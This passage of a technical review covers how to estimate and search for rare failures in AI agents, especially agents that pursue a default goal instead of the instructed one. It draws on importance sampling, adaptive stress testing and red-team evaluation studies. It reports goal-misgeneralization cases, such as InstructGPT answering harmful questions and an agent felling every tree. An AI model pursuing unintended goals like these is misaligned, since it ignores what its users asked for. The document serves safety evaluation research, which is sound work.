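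More recently, He, Tian and colleagues (2026, *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*) trained a risk predictor on the tested policy's own runs, including its failures, and used it to choose bumps and hollows in the ground for a simulated four-legged robot. From about 120,000 weighted runs, they estimated that the robot failed in 0.0358% of runs, or one in 2,800. Random testing would have taken about 280,000 runs to produce 100 failures. The terrain could change at every step, so the weight of a run was the product of the ratios at each step. They fixed the predictor before the evaluation and recorded the actual probability with which the program drew each terrain. They also mixed in some uniform sampling so that no terrain had zero probability.

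They used the same method on a physical arm controlled by pi-0.5, whose task was to put a banana on a plate. From 50 weighted trials, they estimated a failure rate of 11.15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.22% to 16.72%. The weights were very uneven, so the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², was only 12.44 trials. A low effective sample size indicates uneven weights but does not directly measure precision. In the maze example, 2,000 runs split equally have an effective sample size of about 1,020, yet they estimate the collapse rate as precisely as 6,800 random runs would, because the large weights fall mostly on runs that succeed.

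Experiments on language models give evidence of when the savings are large. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave models math word problems with names and numbers filled in by a program, so the probability of each problem is known exactly. They searched for failures with the cross-entropy method. They ran a batch of problems, raised the probability of the names and numbers that appeared in the failures, and repeated this ten times. Uesato and colleagues had rejected this method because their agents failed too rarely to give the search failures to start from, but Kim and colleagues could run hundreds of thousands of problems.

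On one type of problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made 81% of its errors when a particular number was 35. The learned search then needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for a confidence interval of the same width, with the model answering each problem 16 times and the majority answer counting. With a majority of four answers, it needed only 1.06 times fewer runs on the same type of problem. Voting removes chance errors and leaves the problems that the model nearly always gets wrong, which a search can target. Most reductions in the study were far smaller than 156 times, and some were negligible.

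None of these methods helps much if the agent collapses very rarely on every test case, through an unusual sequence of random choices. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates such probabilities for a language model with a fixed prompt. The method adjusts a copy of the model until it produces the rare output more often, samples from the copy, and weights each output by its probability under the original model. For the simplest outputs with probabilities below one in ten million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, including the computation for training the copy. The estimates were still rough, and for events that rare, 95% of the repeated estimates on the smaller model typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. A tester could use the same method on any agent whose action probabilities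 are available, though no one appears to have tried it on goal-conditioned agents.

### Estimating a collapse rate

All these studies estimate how often an agent fails, but none separates collapse from other failures. Adapting the method to collapse changes what the predictor learns and where its data come from.

The predictor should learn the probability that a run ends at the default goal instead of the instructed one. If it learns the probability of any failure, it will steer the search toward long corridors, as a search on regret alone does. Training records are of little use because they contain only training goals and may not show where the agent ended up. The tester would have to run saved earlier versions of the agent on held-out goals and record where each run ends, which is extra work that Uesato and colleagues avoided.

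Earlier versions may also collapse less than the final agent. An agent that can't yet cross a maze can't reliably reach the red ball either, so collapse may appear only once the agent has learned to navigate. A tester who can train new agents could instead make similar ones that collapse more, for example by giving them the red-ball instruction in 99% of training episodes instead of 90%. It is unknown whether these agents would collapse in the same levels as the agent under test, and no published study appears to have tried either approach.

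The rate also needs a clear denominator. The tester should run the solver on every draw from the target distribution, including in the last step of the estimate, and discard the impossible ones, so that the rate describes only solvable test cases. The rate depends heavily on whether it includes test cases that ask for the default goal itself. If nine in ten instructions in use are "go to the red ball", and that is the default goal, a collapse rate of 0.7% over all instructions is 7% over the others.

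Mistakes by the detector also affect the estimate. If the detector wrongly reports a collapse in one of every thousand ordinary runs, the estimate in the maze example rises from 0.7% to 0.8%. A tester should therefore check a random sample of the reported collapses by hand, especially those with large weights.

A tester without a predictor can divide the levels into groups, such as on-route and ordinary. A program generates a million levels from the target distribution and counts how many fall into each group, without running the agent. The tester then draws new levels within each group and runs the agent on them. To estimate the overall collapse rate, the tester multiplies each group's collapse rate by the group's share of the million and adds the results. The maze calculation used the same method but assumed the shares instead of measuring them.

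### When the estimate is wrong

**The final agent may fail in new ways.** Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor does not help if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of the weaker versions. They expected a predictor trained on weaker agents to overestimate risk, which is the safer error. For the humanoid, they also used a network that predicts a higher risk for poses unlike any it has seen. A collapse predictor would be more exposed to this problem. Extra training on varied levels might stop the agent from going to a nearby red ball but leave a rarer tendency to go to the ball when the key is out of sight. The predictor would still direct the search to levels where the ball is nearby.

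**The search may miss a whole group of failures.** Suppose another 0.5% of target levels contain a yellow door, and the agent goes to the door in half of its runs on those levels. The true collapse rate is then about 0.95%. If the search never tries these levels, the estimate stays close to 0.7%, and nothing in the data shows that it is too low.

Trying the yellow-door levels very rarely is hardly better. If the search gives them a total probability of 0.01%, each has a weight of 50. In 4,000 runs, there is an 82% chance that no collapse occurs at the door, and the estimate then stays near 0.7%. Each collapse that occurs there adds 1.25 percentage points. The method is still correct on average, but the tester sees only one estimate, and it will usually be too low.

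Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that a search can miss some failures and underestimate their probability without any warning sign. In their example, failures lie at both ends of a bell curve and the search samples around only one of them. With a practical number of runs, the estimate settles on the probability of that end alone, and the measured error looks acceptable. In one of Owen's examples with two equally likely failure regions, the cross-entropy method moved towards one of them on its own and underestimated the probability by about half. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three failure regions, where a search easily misses the third.

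Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor must have covered the failures well, because otherwise the weighted estimates would have varied wildly. The comparison with millions of random runs is stronger evidence, but a tester will not normally have those runs.

A partial remedy is to take some of the runs directly from the target distribution, an idea Hesterberg (1995) introduced in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. This also limits the weights. If a tenth of the runs come from the target distribution, no weight can exceed 10. In the yellow-door example, 4,000 runs would then contain one collapse at the door on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses the same kind of mixture to put a high-confidence upper limit on a rare failure probability.

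Arief and colleagues deliberately estimate an upper limit on the failure probability. They train a classifier to mark out a region containing every failure, even if it also includes some safe cases, and then estimate the probability of that region. Their guarantee requires, roughly, that making a dangerous case more extreme keeps it dangerous. Mazes probably don't meet this condition, because adding one wall can cause a collapse and adding another can remove it.

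Random testing can run alongside the weighted search as a check. Uesato and colleagues suggest using the random estimate if random testing finds several failures and the weighted estimate otherwise. Running both at worst doubles the number of runs.

The probability that a search tries a particular level may be unknown. In an evolutionary search such as MAP-Elites, it depends on every earlier parent, edit and comparison, and nobody can calculate it in practice. The resulting archive therefore gives no weights. Dividing the number of collapses in the archive by the number of cells gives a figure that depends on the choice of cells and doesn't measure how often collapse occurs in ordinary use.

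*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) shows one way to get a failure rate from a search that moves from case to case in small steps. The method uses a sequence of distributions that starts at the target distribution, with each distribution giving more weight to cases near failure than the last. A Markov chain, a random walk that settles into a chosen distribution, samples each one. The method estimates the ratio between neighbouring distributions from their overlap, then multiplies the ratios to get the failure probability. It needs a continuous safety score that measures how close each run came to failing, and the paper's version also uses the score's gradient. Collapse as defined here either happens or does not, so the tester would have to invent a score, such as how much closer the agent came to the ball than to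 the key, and check that it rises gradually towards collapse.

The high-scoring cells in an archive can still guide a separate estimate by showing which combinations of goal, default and distance deserve more runs. The tester can use those cells as the groups in the grouped estimate, but must draw new levels from the target distribution within each cell, because the stored levels are the worst the search found there.

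## How far found failures speak for an agent's ordinary behaviour

Estimating a collapse rate requires a target distribution and the probability of every test case that ran. Many searches produce only a list of confirmed collapses, and researchers disagree about how much such a list reveals. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) steered tests of four robot models towards risky scenes and found up to 29.7% more failures than the comparison methods. It calls for a shift from fixed benchmarks to tests that seek out failures. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) is more sceptical. It reviews work on adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker designs to make a model err, and concludes that much of this work looked for errors under rules that match no realistic threat.

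### What one collapse proves

A single collapse disproves the claim that an agent always pursues the goal it is given. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that a system is capable of that failure by 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the test procedure reports a failure by mistake. If the tester's checks have a 1% chance of confirming a false collapse, one confirmed collapse raises the odds a hundredfold. When the failure is rare, a clean result hardly changes those odds, however many tests the tester runs.

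The same collapse is poor evidence that the agent collapses often. If a tester runs 520 random tests and sees one failure, then by Kaur's formula the odds of a 0.5% failure rate over a 1% rate rise about sevenfold, because a 1% rate would usually produce about five failures. A single failure can therefore disprove the claim that an agent never fails while supporting the claim that it rarely does.

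Random tests can also miss a defect. For the simulated humanoid that fell once in 110,000 runs, Uesato and colleagues calculated that a tester would need over 300,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing one fall. That is more runs than the agent's whole training, so a tester doing an ordinary number of runs would probably conclude that it never falls. Their search took all its starting poses from the agent's training distribution, so every fall it found could also happen in an ordinary run. A search that edits levels freely may find failures that could not happen in ordinary runs.

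But agents in use also meet situations that training did not include. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post that accompanied the paper by Shah and colleagues, argues that whenever a system acts, it is in effect being tested on something new, with all its earlier experience as training. Continued training during use does not prevent the problem. One of Shah and colleagues' agents kept learning while it chopped trees, but it still cut them all down before it could learn to harvest sustainably. Gilmer and colleagues point out that self-driving cars must cope with stop signs that have blown over and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them.

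This uncertainty about future use is the main argument for studying the worst case. An agent with low regret in its worst level has low average regret under any mix of the levels considered, including a mix that nobody foresaw. The guarantee does not cover other levels. Gilmer and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier that had not yet been broken by attacks that change each pixel by a limited amount. When they altered the background pixels freely and left the digits readable, the classifier got every image wrong. Drawing a line across an image at a random angle produced an error after a median of six tries.

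### Failures that take effort to produce

A strong enough search finds a failure in almost any system, so finding one does little to separate good agents from bad ones. Gilmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on artificial data in which an adversary reliably found errors in a model whose ordinary error rate was below one in 100 million. *Adaptive Stress Testing* notes that an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane too late for anyone to avoid it.

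The solvability check addresses part of this objection. No driver could have avoided the swerving car, so the crash has zero regret and a collapse search would discard it. The check does not help with an agent that collapses in one level out of 100 million, though, and a tester may reasonably decide such an agent is good enough. Gilmer and colleagues accept that errors found by optimisation are "still just errors" and worth removing where possible, but they object to treating those errors as a measure of security.

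In the forum discussion of Shah and colleagues' paper on goal misgeneralization, a reader asked how much "coaxing" the examples had needed. One of the researchers, answering from memory, said that two had needed none. These were an agent that had learned to follow a partner and InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed answers to harmful questions. The researcher said a third example, in which a language model asked the user redundant questions while evaluating expressions, had worked at the first attempt.

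Other failures took considerable tuning to produce. In one small grid world, the researchers wanted an agent to learn to collect shields against monsters and then keep collecting them after the monsters had gone. At first the agent ran away from the monsters, so they made the monsters faster. Some attempts never worked. In one, they suspected that a model trained to summarise news might learn to value stating facts, and so invent facts when summarising essays that had none. It sometimes did, but its behaviour looked more odd than goal-directed. Shah and colleagues label some of their published videos "cherry-picked" and also offer randomly selected ones. When another reader concluded that competent pursuit of the wrong goal was not the usual outcome, the researcher agreed about the systems of the time but not about more capable future ones.

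Most of that effort went into designing training environments that would produce agents with the problem. The examples therefore prove that goal misgeneralization can happen, but they are weak evidence about how often ordinary training causes it. An adversarial search changes the test and keeps the agent fixed, so a confirmed collapse is a real defect of that agent, however long the search ran. The search effort does matter when estimating how often users will run into the defect.

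### Tests that may never arise

In most of the studies that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed, an attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to work within that limit and found none. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could spend days designing subtle stickers, but knocking the sign over needs no expertise and works every time. An attacker could also submit ordinary images until the model got one wrong. Several defences against subtle changes made models worse on ordinary images, and so more vulnerable to this simple method.

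A collapse search can make the same mistake. It might use a million runs to arrange forty pieces of wall into a maze nobody would build, even though the agent also collapses in a plain room when asked for the tomato sauce instead of the soup. Jiang and colleagues found frequent failures of that kind in a grid of sixty combinations, without any search. A tester should therefore try simple goal changes in familiar levels first, then use the search to find failures those changes miss.

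Even when every failure a search finds could occur, the collection can misrepresent which failures are typical. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared failures found by the cross-entropy method with those from random simulation. In one traffic scenario, the cross-entropy method found too few failures in two regions and far too many in a third, where failures were rare.

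Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with the paper's view that a model is easier to attack if it makes mistakes on more of the possible inputs. He argued that the number of possible errors is usually irrelevant, and that what matters is how often errors occur in ordinary use and, for security, whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. By that standard, a collapse that any user can trigger with a plain instruction is serious even if it occurs in a tiny fraction of possible mazes.

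### Comparing agents by their failures

A test developed by searching for one agent's failures may be weak evidence about another agent. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, built hard sets of language questions by removing those a chosen model answered easily, and repeated this with 18 different models. The choice of filtering model could change how the evaluated models ranked. In smaller experiments on questions that people had written to defeat a particular model, that model's scores fell most. The filter also tended to keep questions on which human labellers disagreed, so some of the apparent difficulty came from questions whose correct answer was doubtful.

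How well failures carry over depends on how the tester made them. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, trained adversaries that respond to what the tested agent does, such as a car that merges into its lane. These adversaries still found failures after the tested agent had changed. A fixed sequence of moves is less reusable, because an agent that starts elsewhere or moves faster can escape it. An archived maze is also fixed, so failures found in it probably carry over less well. Tests not fitted to a particular agent can reveal weaknesses that agents share. *OGAM* (2026) combined action templates with the objects in a scene to generate instructions for four robot policies. The policies failed on all 24 feasible instructions, and in the tests they substituted other behaviour for what they were told to do.

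The number of failures found also depends on how the search spends its runs. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) replayed several testing strategies on the same 824 recorded trials. With 50 trials, a strategy that favoured failure-prone scenarios scored 166 on impact-weighted failures, while uniform testing scored 62. With 700 trials, the scores were 1,056 and 858, a much smaller relative advantage. *Where World Models Break* (2026) gave three search methods 64 queries each on the same 12,016 candidates. Random search reached the failure threshold in 10.9% of repetitions and the best guided search in 54.7%, but neither figure estimates how often failures would occur in use.

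The number of failures found also depends on the settings of the search method. *FairTest* (2026) searches for unfair outcomes among cooperating agents, starting from 7,500 random episodes and keeping a chosen share of them for further search. Cutting that share from 20% to 5% raised the number of failures from 1,126.5 to 1,615.9 for agents trained with the IQL algorithm, and from 1,055.1 to 1,429.5 for those trained with QMIX. IQL looked slightly worse than QMIX at either setting, but comparing IQL at 20% with QMIX at 5% would have reversed the ranking. In a different environment, the same cut slightly lowered both counts.

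The breakdown of failures by kind also depends on how the search divides its tests. *CART* (2026) used most of its tests of language models on two kinds of failure. A third kind, exposure of the model's identity, received fewer tests but had the highest failure rate.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two such rates can be compared only if the measurements are valid and estimate the same quantity, defined by a stated distribution of tests and a stated criterion for failure. Otherwise, it is like comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. Studies commonly differ in how they combine repeated attempts. If an agent collapses in 10% of runs, a study that counts a level as failed when any of ten independent runs collapses will report about 65%.

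Applying the same search to two systems can still give a useful comparison. *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes a version of its search that runs two systems side by side on the same random seeds and rewards the search when one fails and the other does not. The researchers used it to compare ACAS X, a new system that warns pilots of collisions, with its predecessor, TCAS. In 27,000 flight paths from 2,700 simulated encounters, they found 28 near collisions, from 10 encounters, that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they reversed the roles, they found 39, from 22 encounters. The difference in near collisions is small, especially since several paths came from the same encounter, but the difference in encounters is proportionally larger. ACAS X was also safer in large random simulations, with a 17% to 54% lower probability of near collision. A tester could use the same approach to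 compare an agent's default-goal collapse before and after retraining.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing tries to make found failures more relevant by looking for the likeliest one. A reinforcement learning algorithm plays the part of the environment. At each step it observes the simulator's state s, if the simulator reveals it, and chooses a disturbance x, such as a pilot's turn or a gust of wind. It receives the reward

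- log p(x | s) at each step before the end, where p is the probability of that disturbance in ordinary operation
- R_E, a large constant, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d measures how far the run was from failing.

Adding the logarithms gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. If R_E is large enough, the algorithm first learns to cause a failure and then looks for a more probable way to cause it. The distance d guides it before it has found any failure.

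Suppose each move of the hypothetical maze agent slips with probability 0.1, and one slip in the right place brings the red ball into view and triggers a collapse. With R_E = 100, a 12-step run with one slip scores 100 + ln 0.1 + 11 ln 0.9, or about 96.5. A 12-step run that needs four slips for the same collapse scores about 89.9. Each extra slip makes the run nine times less probable, so the search favours the one-slip run, which is 729 times more probable than the four-slip run.

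In the aircraft study, the disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres. Searches of 100 encounters between two aircraft found 18 near collisions, defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Several happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond to a warning. In encounters between three aircraft, the search found cases where all three received the same instruction and none gained separation, a rare problem the developers already knew of and were fixing.

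A search's results are only as realistic as its model of ordinary operation. In the aircraft study, some near collisions required a pilot to accelerate suddenly towards another aircraft. The researchers judged these even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots receive earlier alerts that the simulator left out. The search may also miss the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found more probable failures with deep reinforcement learning than with the tree search used in the aircraft study. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) reports that such searches tend to converge on a single failure, so they show little of the range of failures.

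*ROBOGATE* (2026) notes that adaptive stress testing deals with sequences of events, not fixed settings such as a maze layout. A tester could treat the layout as one more random draw and add the logarithm of its probability to the score, though no published study appears to have done this for collapse. This would not help if object positions are uniformly random, because every placement is equally probable. The probabilities would have to come from real layouts, for example from a record of where people leave things.

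### Plausible levels and several kinds of use

A simpler approach is to forbid implausible tests. Qin and colleagues describe a grid game in which one agent chases another. A chaser that could jump straight to its target would always win, so they limit it to one square per step. *GOOSE* (Ransiek, Plaum and colleagues, 2024) tests a lane-keeping system with scenarios based on a United Nations regulation. In one, another car starts 20 to 40 metres ahead and brakes, and the search can shape that car's path only within limits on acceleration and steering.

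Limits meant to keep a search realistic can exclude real dangers along with absurd ones. For example, a search that only allows upright stop signs would miss failures caused by signs that the wind has tilted. To test for default-goal collapse, a tester might run one search that changes only the instruction, another that also moves objects, and a third that rebuilds the walls, and report the results separately. Readers can then judge which of these changes could occur where they plan to use the agent.

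A tester who can estimate collapse rates can report them for several named target distributions instead of choosing one. In the earlier maze example, the agent collapses in 60% of runs in levels where the ball lies on the way to the key, and in 0.1% of runs elsewhere. Suppose a second agent collapses in 5% of runs in those levels and 1% elsewhere. The table gives both agents' overall rates in three imagined settings.

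| Setting | Levels with the ball on the way | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open halls | 0.1% | 0.16% | 1.0% |
| Mixed rooms | 1% | 0.70% | 1.04% |
| Narrow corridors | 10% | 6.1% | 1.4% |

The first agent is better if fewer than about 1.6% of levels have the ball on the way. A buyer can judge whether that condition holds without knowing anything about the search. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for image classifiers. One defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice, however often attackers were present.

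### Treating a failure as a hypothesis

A found collapse can also suggest a cause that the tester can check in ordinary cases. If the agent sees the ball before the key in most of the archived mazes, the tester can draw 2,000 levels from the target distribution, work out which object comes into view first along the shortest route, and run the agent once in each. If the agent collapses in 30 of the 600 levels where the ball comes first and in one of the other 1,400, the pattern from the search also holds in ordinary use. If it collapses in one or two levels of each group, the collapses in the archive probably depend on something rarer. Either result is better evidence about ordinary behaviour than another hundred archived mazes would be.

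The first explanation for a failure may be wrong. When robot policies kept going for the original object after the instruction changed, Jiang and colleagues separately tested whether the policies were insensitive to language. They compared the movements that the policies predicted at each internal layer under different instructions. Random sentences generally changed the predictions most, followed by instructions naming another object in the scene, then those naming an absent object. The policies were therefore sensitive to language, and a developer who assumed otherwise might have tried to fix the wrong problem.

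A confirmed cause of failure can also be used to decide when an agent should not be used. *ROBOGATE* samples a robot's operating conditions uniformly, then concentrates on the boundary where failures begin, and fits a statistical model of the risk. An operator can use the model to set limits, such as not using the robot in a certain range of conditions.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

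*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. It links only the last to acceptance and certification. The table applies similar distinctions to decisions about collapse.

| Decision | Evidence that supports it | Value of a search that finds nothing |
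|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a defect to fix | One collapse that passes the confirmation checks | Inconclusive |
| Which of two agents is more reliable | Rates under the same target distributions, or equal searches of both | Some, if an equal search finds collapses in the other agent |
| Whether the collapse rate is below a limit | Random or properly weighted runs | Some, from its random runs or from earlier trials on known agents |
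| Whether collapse never happens | A check of every case, or a proof | None, unless the search covered every case |

If n independent random runs contain no collapse, a standard rule puts the rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. Kaur calculates that 299 tests without a collapse are enough to rule out a rate of 1% at that confidence level. Showing that a rate is very low takes too many runs to be practical. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that considers one accident worse than the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To show that its car is safe enough, it would have to drive at least that far.

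The random part of the frozen search described earlier could contribute to such a claim. If the search tries 156,000 test cases and draws a tenth of them fresh from the generator, it has 15,600 random levels. If the agent does not collapse in the first run on any of these, its collapse rate is probably below 0.02%, provided the generator matches the target distribution. The edited levels do not count towards this sample. A few clean runs on one level also prove little about that level, since ten clean runs on a maze are still compatible with a 26% collapse rate on it. In the simulated security tests of *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), the search reached a depth of at most 13 on any one candidate, but certifying a failure rate required a depth of 23, so it certified none.

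An empty search can also support a low rate if the tester knows how often the search succeeds against good and bad agents. Let q₁ be the probability that it finds a collapse in an agent that collapses often, and q₀ the probability that it finds one in an agent that rarely does. By Kaur's formula, n independent empty searches multiply the odds that the agent collapses often by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

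Suppose an adversarial search finds a failure with probability q₁ if the agent's ordinary failure rate is the higher of two possible values, and q₀ if it is the lower. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one empty search divides the odds of the higher rate by nine. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 random tests without a failure to have the same effect. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, even five empty searches divide the odds by less than eight. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, an empty search gives no evidence about which rate is correct, however powerful the method.

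A tester could estimate q₁ and q₀ by running the search on agents whose collapse rates are known, including some trained to collapse, though no published study appears to have done this. The estimates would be rough with only a few agents, and agents trained to collapse may be easier to catch than those that collapse by accident.

Without such a trial, a search that finds no failures may only have been weak. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences for image classifiers that later attacks showed to be less robust than first reported. They recommend looking for "hardness inversion", where a system appears to do better against a stronger attacker. For example, a search that may move both objects and walls can build every maze that a search limited to moving objects can, so if only the limited search finds collapses, the wider one has missed some.

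Claiming that collapse never happens requires a different kind of evidence. *Adaptive Stress Testing* points out that formal verification can prove that a model contains no violations, but struggles with large systems. In a small enough case, the tester can run every possible placement. With fixed walls and 100 open squares, there are 970,200 ways to place the agent, the green key and the red ball, fewer than the roughly 1.56 million runs in the frozen search's budget. If the agent and the maze are both deterministic, one run of each placement would show whether, with those walls, the agent ever collapses towards the ball when told to fetch the key.
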